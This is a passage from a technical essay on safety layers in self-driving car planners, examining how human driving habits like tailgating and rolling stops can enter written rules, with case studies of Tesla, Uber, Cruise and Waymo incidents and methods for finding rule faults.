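If the car can brake at 4 m/s², as the rules assume, both planners in the middle row avoid a collision when the car in front makes an emergency stop, despite their different gaps. If worn brakes limit it to 3.5 m/s², the planner trained on 30 m hits the car in front at about 5 km/h in the worst case, and the one trained on 15 m hits it at about 20 km/h. The emergency tests therefore need to include cases where the rules' assumptions fail. Otherwise, a habit that uses up the safety margin will look harmless.

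Measuring the habit directly also takes far less driving than counting crashes. A team would need roughly 5,000 simulated miles per planner to detect a doubling of SafetyNet's rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, but only a few trips to detect a difference of several metres in following distance.

It is hard to prepare two sets of demonstrations that differ only in following distance. An engineer could sort existing recordings by following distance, but drivers who tailgate may also brake later and change lanes more often, so the sets would differ in several habits at once. If the engineer instead edited the recordings to shorten the gaps, the braking would no longer match, because the driver was responding to the original gaps. The cleanest method is probably to have the same drivers repeat the same routes, once at each following distance.

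Engineers should also test several shares of altered demonstrations. A planner that always picks the best-scoring gap may ignore a habit that appears in 40% of otherwise similar recordings but adopt it completely at 60%. A single test at 40% would then wrongly suggest that the habit is harmless.

Tian and Shi partially ran this test in *PEDRA*, using three drivers under the same RSS minimum. But their drivers differed in more than one habit, and their controller did not strictly enforce the rules. Vitelli and colleagues switched the rules on and off, but they varied the amount of training data, from 5 to 300 hours, rather than the habits in it. The fallback layer kept safety events low even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of data, which shows it can make up for inexperience. A planner trained on 300 hours of tailgating would pose a different problem, because it would drive competently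 and stay close to whatever limit the rules set.

### Programmed habits

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has reproduced several human driving habits on public roads. The driver must supervise it and remains legally responsible. The public records of these cases don't describe a separate rule layer, so they can't be used to measure how well one works, but they help show where a habit came from.

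The best-documented habit did not come from training data. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" function that engineers had deliberately programmed. It let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The function worked only under certain conditions:

- The driver had enabled it in the profile settings.
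- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- The car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. Tesla released the rolling-stop function in October 2020 and discussed it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in two meetings in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. A software update disabled the function, and Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that later versions would not include it.

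Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Claims Journal, 2022). Stopping distances partly support him: at 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 2 m. But his argument depends on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop gives it more time to detect a cyclist it has missed.

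This is a clear real-world example of the relocation claim. People had written a common human habit into the rules, with precise conditions, so retraining the learned part would not have removed it. The car would have passed an audit that checked only whether it followed its programmed rules.

### Learned habits and driving profiles

A later version of FSD, version 12, rolled through a stop sign for a different reason. A neural network had replaced most of the hand-written driving code. Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had basically none. In a demonstration described by InsideEVs, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that, in the company's data, only 0.5% of people come to a complete stop at stop signs.

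If that figure is right, full stops are far too rare for a planner to learn to favour them by imitation. Under the maximum-entropy formula, a rolling stop would have a lower cost than a full stop by ln(0.995/0.005), or 5.3. That is about twice the cost difference of 2.64 between the 15 m and 35 m gaps in the three-gap example.

Engineers would have to count each full stop 199 times to give full stops equal weight in training. According to Musk, Tesla trained the system specially to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Tesla's *Article 39* describes the network at the core of FSD as learning to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Choosing good drivers excludes reckless ones from the data but leaves in any habit that nearly all good drivers share.

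A rolling stop looks the same from outside the car whether it was learned or programmed. In February 2023, a year after the rolling-stop recall, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD. The reasons that Fortune (2023) lists include incomplete stops, driving straight on from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits. Observers cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether these faults came from data or code.

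Tesla has also offered speeding as a setting. In October 2025 it introduced a driving profile called Mad Max. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes the release note, which describes "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY". More assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed, according to another line of the notes quoted in EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Within a day, owners posted videos of cars driving more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs. The higher maximum speed was a product decision, but the rolling stops could have come from the profile or from the training data. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and stressed that the driver remains responsible.

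### The US investigation of traffic violations

In the same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by an estimated 2.88 million Teslas equipped with FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports concern cars that ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Six red-light cases ended in crashes, four of them with injuries. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

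These violations look more like errors than habits learned from human drivers. At least some of the cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction, which few human drivers do. Those cars had probably detected the light, but they may then have misread it or mistaken another lane's signal for their own.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a December letter to Tesla, asks for the evidence needed to tell these explanations apart. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and had added railway crossings to the investigation. For each crash, it wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the system perceived, whether that was accurate and what the system planned to do. This can distinguish a perception error from a planning decision. To establish that a bad decision was a learned habit,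 investigators would also need to know how often the human drivers in the training data did the same thing.

In early September 2026, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the process, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). A separate investigation into FSD's performance in poor visibility moved to the more advanced engineering-analysis stage in March.

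A newer complaint concerns Tesla's driverless Robotaxis, which have no supervising driver to take responsibility. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA began reviewing a petition about them in October 2026. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, with no crashes, and the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. If the cars did speed, they may have learned it from human drivers, missed a sign, or used an outdated map. A speed cap in the rule layer would block the learned habit but would not help if the car had the wrong speed limit.

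## Finding faults in the rule layer itself

A habit audit checks what the rules permit, but it assumes the rules work as intended. Written safety logic also has faults, and three incidents involving cars from Uber, Cruise and Waymo show several of them. None of the causes published so far involves a learned driving style, so these incidents are evidence only about written safety logic.

### Six kinds of fault

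| Fault | Example | How it shows in logs or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Nothing in the rules covers a police car that weaves across the lanes to slow traffic | A violation or near miss with no intervention, although every check passed |
| False assumption about other road users | The car in front brakes at 9 m/s² and the rule assumes at most 8 | Measured behaviour outside the assumed limits, even on days when nothing happens |
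| Correct rule, wrong perception | The sensors report a 15 m gap as 40 m | The decision fits the recorded inputs, but the inputs don't fit the real scene |
| Two rules in conflict | One rule requires the car to stay still and another requires it to move out of the way | Both rules apply at once, and reversing their order reverses the decision |
| Harmful response | The car pulls over after a crash while somebody is underneath it | The harm begins after the intervention, and a replay without it ends better |
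| Suppressed or delayed alarm | The planner waits before braking in case the alarm is false | A gap between the time of the alarm and the time of the brake command |

A missing rule is the hardest fault to find because the log looks normal. An incident can also seem to come from a missing rule when it has another cause. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, describes a Waymo robotaxi that met a rolling roadblock, in which a California police car zigzags across a freeway to hold traffic back. The robotaxi tried to drive past. Hogan argues that driving is partly social behaviour and that no ready-made rule covers such a moment. That is plausible, but the software may equally have had a rule and failed to recognise the manoeuvre.

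A response can also do harm by being too weak. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road but only slow down instead of stopping.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). With two details from press accounts of the investigation, the sequence was:

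1. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). It kept tracking her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
2. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.
3. A function called action suppression then held back any planned braking for one second and alerted the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* explains that engineers had added it to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms.
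4. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

A second design choice made the delay worse. Once a crash was unavoidable, the system relied on the operator instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), Uber did without emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior."

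A simplified calculation shows how much a one-second delay matters. A car travelling at 20 m/s is about 24 m away from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. If it brakes at 8 m/s² at once, it hits her at about 15 km/h, or at about 33 km/h if the brakes take a fifth of a second to respond. If it waits a second before braking, it has 4 m left and hits her at about 66 km/h.

The record supports two technical failures, first in classification and prediction and then in the written braking logic. If the system had predicted her path three seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time with a half-second response and ordinary braking at 4 m/s². The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's collision warning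 and emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

### False interventions

Uber's engineers were trying to prevent false interventions, in which the rule layer acts when there is no danger, such as by braking hard for a plastic bag. The passengers get a jolt, and the driver behind may have no time to react.

Suppose the automated car in the car-following scene has a human driver 15 m behind it, also at 15 m/s, who takes one second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes to a stop at 4 m/s² for no reason, the human stops with about 9 m to spare. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the human hits it at about 27 km/h. The driver behind sets this gap, so the automated car can't choose it the way it chooses its distance from the car in front.

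False alarms can also greatly outnumber real emergencies. Suppose a detector produces a false alarm every 1,000 km and a real emergency arises every 100,000 km. Then about 99% of the hard stops in the logs are unnecessary, and almost every complaint will be about those. An engineer who adds a one-second delay may remove most of these unnecessary stops. The delay does harm only in a real emergency, and a 50,000 km trial has about a 60% chance of containing none. The change would look like a clear improvement in the logs.

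Streetsblog (2018) relays an account of this pressure at Uber, in which two anonymous sources told The Information that the company had tuned its braking to react less to unidentified objects. The journalist Timothy Lee explained that more cautious software is safer but brakes unnecessarily more often, which makes the ride less comfortable. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes in autonomous mode and had struck something in only two. That is consistent with other drivers running into them, but the total does not show how many of those crashes followed unnecessary braking.

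A delay of this kind brings comfort, which the learned part normally handles, back into the rule layer, where it competes directly with safety. This form of relocation can happen without anyone copying a human habit, so better demonstrations would not prevent it.

A better compromise than waiting is for the planner to brake moderately while it checks the alarm. In the Tempe calculation, braking at 4 m/s² during the one-second check and at 8 m/s² afterwards lowers the impact speed from 66 to about 46 km/h. If the alarm is false, the car has lost 4 m/s of speed and the driver behind has room to respond. Even if the car brakes at 8 m/s² for the full second and then holds its speed, the human driver in the example is still nearly 6 m away at the closest point.

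### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the car correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. The car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped.

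The written logic then determined whether the car stayed still or pulled over out of traffic, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, according to a recall notice filed with NHTSA. The car misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, so it pulled over. It moved about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software did not classify or track her. The car also had its location wrong and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had little to gain from moving.

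Pulling over after a minor side collision is a reasonable rule, and the trigger here was a perception error that misclassified the collision. But the rule also made the car vulnerable to such an error. When the software is uncertain, the car should stay where it is, because moving by mistake can drag somebody along the road, which is worse than blocking a lane. The software had tracked a pedestrian moments earlier, so a rule that forbade the car to move until it had accounted for everyone it had just been tracking would have kept it still, even with the wrong collision type.

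According to Cruise, California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company later recalled the collision software. The public findings identify the misclassified impact and the unsuitable pull-over, but they don't establish how much of the classification was learned and how much was hand-coded.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025–2026

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025 after media reports that one of its cars had driven round a stopped bus, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That incident was in Atlanta. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway and that the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school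 buses in Austin*.

Waymo's later recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a different fault. The software had features to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car waited for a bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule to clear the path, though reasonable in itself, could then override the equally reasonable rule to wait, and the car would drive on.

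The features for priority vehicles already existed, but the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do, which led it to conclude more often that it was impeding somebody. A rule that had caused no known violations of this kind became dangerous because a different part of the software had changed.

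| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| October 2025 | Waymo's engineers identify the cause |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin stops for a bus, then passes it |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

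Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. After the fix, the software no longer ranked clearing the way above staying still for a bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, after the update. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by January.

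The best-documented later case went wrong in another way, when a person's wrong answer released a car that had stopped as the law required. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus with the stop arms still out. Four human drivers had already gone past, and a fifth followed. A rule that kept the car still whenever its own sensors detected an extended arm might have prevented this, but it would also strand the car whenever the sensors falsely detected one. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

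NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the query is meant to determine their causes. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The record suggests that the ranking of two rules, combined with changed predictions, caused the incidents before the fix, but the cause of most of the later ones is still unknown.

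### Ways of searching for faults

Waiting for incidents is a poor way to find faults, so engineers use several kinds of search.

**Falsification** is the search for a simulated scenario in which the complete planner breaks a stated requirement. The engineer chooses a number that measures the margin, such as the smallest gap during a run, and a program varies the scenario to push that number below zero. For example, DriveIRL's safety filter accepts a gap of 35 m at 15 m/s. If the car brakes only as hard as the filter assumes, and the search gradually makes the car in front brake harder, the first collision occurs at about 3.7 m/s², just above the 3.5 m/s² the filter assumes. Falsification finds false assumptions and harmful responses efficiently, but only in scenarios the simulator can produce, so it will miss a rolling roadblock if nobody has included one.

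**Checking for contradictions** requires no driving. A logic solver takes two rules and looks for a situation in which both apply and no action satisfies both. In simplified form, Waymo's two rules were "stay still while a school bus has its stop arm out" and "move if you are impeding a priority vehicle". A school bus is also a priority vehicle, so a solver would find the conflict. Forty rules make 780 pairs, which a computer can check easily, and 9,880 sets of three. The solver should consider every prediction the software could make, not just those it makes today, because a new release could otherwise make the result out of date. If the planner ranks its rules, an engineer also has to read each conflict and decide whether the ranking resolves it correctly.

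Varying one assumption at a time shows which errors matter most. The table gives the speed at which the car behind would hit the stopped car in the worst case, starting from the RSS distance of 25.7 m and changing one value each time.

| What is different from the assumption | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| The measured gap is 2 m too long | 14 km/h |
| The car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 17 km/h |
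| The car behind brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead of 4 | 20 km/h |
| The car behind responds in 1 second instead of 0.5 | 36 km/h |

Here a late response does by far the most damage, so any function that delays braking deserves close scrutiny. The ranking depends on the size of each error, so the engineer should choose plausible changes. Changing one assumption at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination, so a second round should vary the assumptions in pairs.

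**Reviewing the logs** means examining every intervention and every near miss without one. Engineers can replay each intervention's scene in simulation with the intervention removed. If nothing bad happens in the replay, the intervention was probably false. If the replay ends better than the real drive, the intervention was harmful. Engineers should review suppressed alarms in the same way, because no one complains about an alarm that didn't cause braking. Near misses without an intervention point to missing rules, false assumptions or perception errors.

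The car's logs are not enough for this last group. If the software never detected a stop arm, its log shows an ordinary drive past a parked bus. Outside records can provide some of the missing evidence. Waymo's monitoring found the first case in September, but much of the later evidence came from a count by the school district in Austin, where buses have cameras that film passing vehicles.

### Are written faults easier to correct?

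The best reply to the relocation claim is that moving errors into the rules is worth doing, because engineers can read a rule, trace a failure to it and correct it once for a whole fleet. A fault in a learned cost is spread across thousands of weights, and retraining to remove it can disturb other behaviour.

The Uber case supports only part of this. The one-second delay was easy to read because engineers had written it deliberately. It still was not removed before Herzberg's death, because the people responsible saw it as a solution to false alarms. Afterwards, investigators could name the function, state how long the delay lasted and explain its purpose. A similar delay learned by a network would have been much harder to diagnose.

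Waymo traced its first school-bus fault to its cause within about six weeks of the first known case and had updated every affected car within eight. It could also describe the error in a few sentences that a regulator can check. But the fault involved two parts of the software, and reading the priority rule alone would not have shown that new predictions would trigger it. The Cruise crash also involved a rule that seemed sensible but was given the wrong collision type.

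Correcting faults has the weakest record. Besides the school-bus incidents after the fix, Waymo had repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen Waymo cars that drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Waymo attributed the fault to giving other freeway hazards too high a priority, not recognising the zone, or both. It had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Waymo then took its cars off freeways while it worked on a lasting remedy. A second recall, for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, went better, and Waymo had fixed that fault before it filed the notice.

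The reply holds best for faults that lie wholly within the rules, such as a wrong order of priorities, which is easy to change. Making a car recognise every closed lane is harder, and a new ranking doesn't help when the car has not detected the cones.

Correcting a whole fleet at once is also a limited advantage of written rules. A company can send out a retrained network as easily as a revised rule, and the same update process spread Waymo's August fault to some 3,000 cars. But revising a rule is a smaller and more predictable change than retraining a network, and engineers can test it against the cases that exposed the rule's fault.

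Inherited habits are also harder to notice. All these corrections began when somebody noticed a crash or a violation. Resetting a braking value that lets the rules accept the demonstrators' 15 m gap takes seconds, but the car may drive for years without an incident that prompts anyone to check it. Comparing the car with human drivers may not expose the habit either. According to the filing with NHTSA, Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the school-bus recall. That is a sensible way to judge how much risk a fault adds, but by that measure a habit the car shares with most drivers adds none.

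## Comparing the layered design with its alternatives and deciding whether it is safe enough

The layered design's faults count against it only if another design would do better. The main alternatives are a planner written entirely by hand, a single learned system trained with safety penalties, and a planner that learns its constraints from human driving. In the car-following scene, where the drivers stay 15 m behind the car ahead, each design gets its following distance from a different source.

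| Design | What sets the following distance | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned style under fixed rules | The written minimum, because the drivers prefer less | 25.7 m |
| Written wholly by hand | A number that an engineer enters | Whatever the engineer chose |
| One learned system with penalties | The drivers' habit, weighed against the penalty | 15 m or more |
| Constraints learned from driving | The shortest gap that counts as normal in the recordings | Possibly 15 m or less |

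### A planner written wholly by hand

Engineers can read a hand-written planner from end to end, and it needs no recordings of human driving. Agarwal (2026), who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, writes in *Compound AI* that modular systems, which split driving into separate stages, have similar advantages: they need little data, and engineers can inspect and test each stage by itself. However, modular systems adapt poorly to new places and rare situations.

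They also tend to drive less naturally. Rosbach's planner drove more like a person with learned weights than with expert-tuned ones, and the hand-written fallback layer in SafetyNet made the car more hesitant.

Planners written entirely by hand can also contain human driving habits, as Tesla's programmed rolling stop showed, but the habits are easier to find. A programmer has to enter a value such as a 15 m following distance in the code, where a reviewer can question it.

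### One learned system with safety penalties

In an end-to-end design, a single learned system turns sensor data into a trajectory. No written layer can block the result, so safety depends only on training. Supporters argue that rules fail to capture some driving decisions. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gives the example of avoiding a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. He argues that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value", according to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. qwagrox quotes his view that learning such values from data is easier than codifying them.

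The best evidence for the design is Gigaflow, a self-taught policy that rarely crashed in simulation. It used no human data, so it did not inherit habits such as rolling stops, which a system that imitates people learns along with their values.

A penalty discourages a habit but doesn't rule it out. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a robot trained with a safety reward still did better with a filter than without one.

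A single learned system is also hard to prove reliable. Mobileye once argued that such a system might run for a few hours between failures, but that each further tenfold improvement would be harder than the last. It pointed to a live Tesla demonstration with about one failure an hour, a figure that is now out of date, since Tesla operates robotaxis without a driver. But without a written safety layer to prove correct, developers still have to show reliability by counting failures over long distances.

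### Constraints learned from demonstrations

The layered planner learns its cost function and follows hand-written constraints. In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) instead write the cost function by hand and learn the constraints. They argue that a simple formula can describe a smooth ride, but the room a car should leave depends on where it is. For example, a fixed clearance for passing parked cars works on most streets but leaves no path on a narrow one.

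Their method, developed at Huawei, has four steps:

1. Train a network to compress and rebuild pictures of recorded traffic. It rebuilds unfamiliar situations badly, so a large error marks driving unlike the recordings.
2. Let a planner choose the best of 91 candidate trajectories by a hand-written cost, subject to the constraints learned so far.
3. Label the driver's own actions as permitted. Label the planner's actions as forbidden where they look unlike human driving.
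4. Train the constraint on these labels, then repeat from step 2.

An engineer can later change the cost without retraining the constraint. On recordings from the US 101 freeway, 0.5% of the resulting plans led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In another 1.6% of cases, no candidate satisfied the constraint. The other vehicles followed their recorded movements, so some of these collisions might not have happened in real traffic. The test also scored single plans rather than continuous driving, so it can't show whether errors build up.

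Step 3 permits whatever the drivers did, including leaving a 15 m gap. It may also forbid unusual caution. On a crowded freeway where nobody leaves 60 m, a plan that opens such a gap can be as abnormal by the network's measure as one that nearly touches the car ahead. Because the constraint is based on what is normal, this design turns the drivers' habits into rules without anyone having decided that it should.

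Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, place a learned constraint beside written ones. They fit a function φ to recorded driving so that

p(next state | current state) ∝ exp(−φ)

and the planner may make only moves for which φ is at most 0.05. As in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, common behaviour gets a low cost, but here a low cost also means permission. The written limits are a top speed of 13.9 m/s, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a distance of 10 m to the vehicle ahead. At top speed, 10 m is about 0.7 seconds of travel. The RSS formula, with the values from the car-following scene, would require about 23 m.

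Geng and colleagues report almost no breaches of the learned constraint. The table gives breach rates for their planner and three others on a recording of junction traffic that they had not used for training. The convex planner appears to be DRIVE.

| Planner | Learned constraint | Speed constraint | Collision constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex planner | 0.08% | 5.84% | 3.31% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.08% | 5.61% | 3.45% |
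| Inverse constraint learning | 0.06% | 5.25% | 3.28% |
| Beam search | 0.00% | 32.22% | 3.83% |

The collision column probably counts moments when the car came within 10 m of the vehicle ahead, so not all of them were crashes. Even so, beam search broke the speed constraint about a third of the time and never broke the learned one. A constraint that every planner satisfies, including one that drives badly, can't be used to distinguish good driving from bad. On a roundabout and a highway, DRIVE never broke the learned constraint, but it broke the collision constraint 4.7% and 4.6% of the time, respectively. Geng and colleagues write that DRIVE had the lowest average breach rate, although constrained policy optimisation had a slightly lower rate on both junction recordings.

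Learned constraints may still be useful for things like clearance on narrow streets, where engineers struggle to write a good rule. They are a poor choice for following distance, because a formula exists and drivers often get the distance wrong.

### Why a low breach count stops being informative

Written rules have the same problem. If a planner doesn't use a rule, many breaches of it mean that the planner drives badly by that standard. But once the planner deletes every candidate that breaks the rule, the count falls to nearly zero whatever the rule requires. In the car-following scene, the count in steady following is zero whether the minimum gap is 25.7 m or, with the higher braking value, 15 m.

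Most of the remaining breaches come from cut-ins and faults. Some breaches caused by faults go unrecorded, because a car that misjudges the gap can record full compliance. The breach count is still useful because a sudden rise may reveal a software error, but it is very weak evidence of whether the rule is strict enough.

An assessor can learn more from a measure that the planner was not built to satisfy. The assessor could let the car drive with an assumed braking rate of 6 m/s² and score the recording with 4 m/s². Every minute of steady following at 15 m then counts as a breach, and the company has to justify the difference. The assessor could also measure the gaps with a roadside camera, which doesn't share the car's perception errors.

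### What companies say they run

Waymo runs a layered system but uses learning in both layers. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes a separate "AI-based safety system" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This system uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The limits may be fixed, but partly learned software helps judge whether a trajectory breaks them. A proof about the limits doesn't cover that judgment, so engineers have to retest the software after retraining it.

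Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Waymo has more experience of driverless operation than most companies, but Axios points out that it also gains if regulators adopt standards that favour its head start.

Human habits may also enter Waymo's planner less directly than they used to. Waymo writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* that it once relied heavily on human driving data but now has far more data from its own driverless cars. This change doesn't remove old habits by itself, because a car that follows too closely produces recordings that can teach the next version to follow too closely, unless the evaluation software flags them.

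Other companies keep the second layer closer to fixed rules. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end model with a parallel "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. That car has a level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it, and its safety record will reflect the driver's corrections as well as the software's. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) keeps RSS outside learning, on the grounds that it encodes principles that "don't need to be learned". That is a reasonable description of the formula, but the formula does not supply the braking values it requires.

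GM is more critical of the basic layered design. Agarwal accepts that guardrails make an end-to-end model safer, but argues that engineers still can't easily see why the model proposed a trajectory or validate the whole system. The objection is fair because engineers can learn little from a log of blocked plans about what the model will propose next. GM keeps the guardrails and adds readable intermediate outputs, such as maps and the tracks of other vehicles.

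Tesla and Wayve both describe their systems as end-to-end. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Elluswamy contrasts Tesla's single network with rivals that separate perception, planning and control. Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that one network takes in the sensor data and outputs the driving actions.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that a company can't just add data and hope that errors disappear. He wants an end-to-end architecture that is also "functionally safe" and supports a safety case. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, describes the company's architecture as "safety-by-design" and mentions robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026. An assessor can't determine from either phrase whether a separate component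 can veto a trajectory, which matters more than whether a company calls its system end-to-end.

### Independence of the layers

Two layers are safer than one only if they tend to fail at different times. Suppose each layer overlooks a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both layers overlook the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If the failures all come from perception software that both layers use, both overlook her once in 1,000. Even if only a tenth of the failures are shared, both layers fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent.

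Company descriptions show that the layer that generates trajectories and the layer that checks them can share some components. Waymo's validation layer is separate from the model that generates trajectories, but one component, the World Decoder, produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. GM's readable tracks and maps can feed both the trajectory generator and the guardrails. This makes errors easier to diagnose, but a mistake in the tracks or maps can affect both layers. Mobileye emphasises independent sensing paths that use cameras, radar and lidar. Waymo also uses all three sensor types, which protects against the failure of one sensor but not against an error in the software that combines their data.

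Evaluation also needs to be independent of the planner. Waymo uses software called the Critic to find bad driving, and warns that without a good critic the planner risks "grading its own homework". But the planner, the Critic and the simulator all derive from the same foundation model, so they could share the same weaknesses. An assessor should therefore also ask for evidence that doesn't come from these models, such as footage from the Austin school district's bus cameras.

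Two layers can share a flaw because they rely on the same sensor or because they reproduce the same human habit. If engineers fit the style cost and the braking values to the same recordings, both layers learn from the same tailgaters. Separate hardware would not expose this, so the assessor has to check the source of each number in the rules.

### The evidence an assessor should ask for

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* sets out twelve criteria for deciding whether a new version is ready. It acknowledges that no single metric is enough and that the industry has no agreed way to decide this. For a layered planner, these five kinds of evidence are the most directly relevant to whether the rules contain inherited habits.

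| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results with each layer switched off | What each layer contributes | A planner trained with a filter may depend on it |
| Intervention rates over time, by cause | Whether the learned part is improving | Looser rules also reduce interventions |
| Sensitivity to each parameter | Which numbers safety depends on | Errors that matter only together stay hidden |
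| Near misses as well as collisions | Habits that seldom cause a crash | Near-miss limits copied from the rules hide what the rules permit |
| Independence of the layers | Whether one fault can defeat both | Separate software may still share data or sensors |

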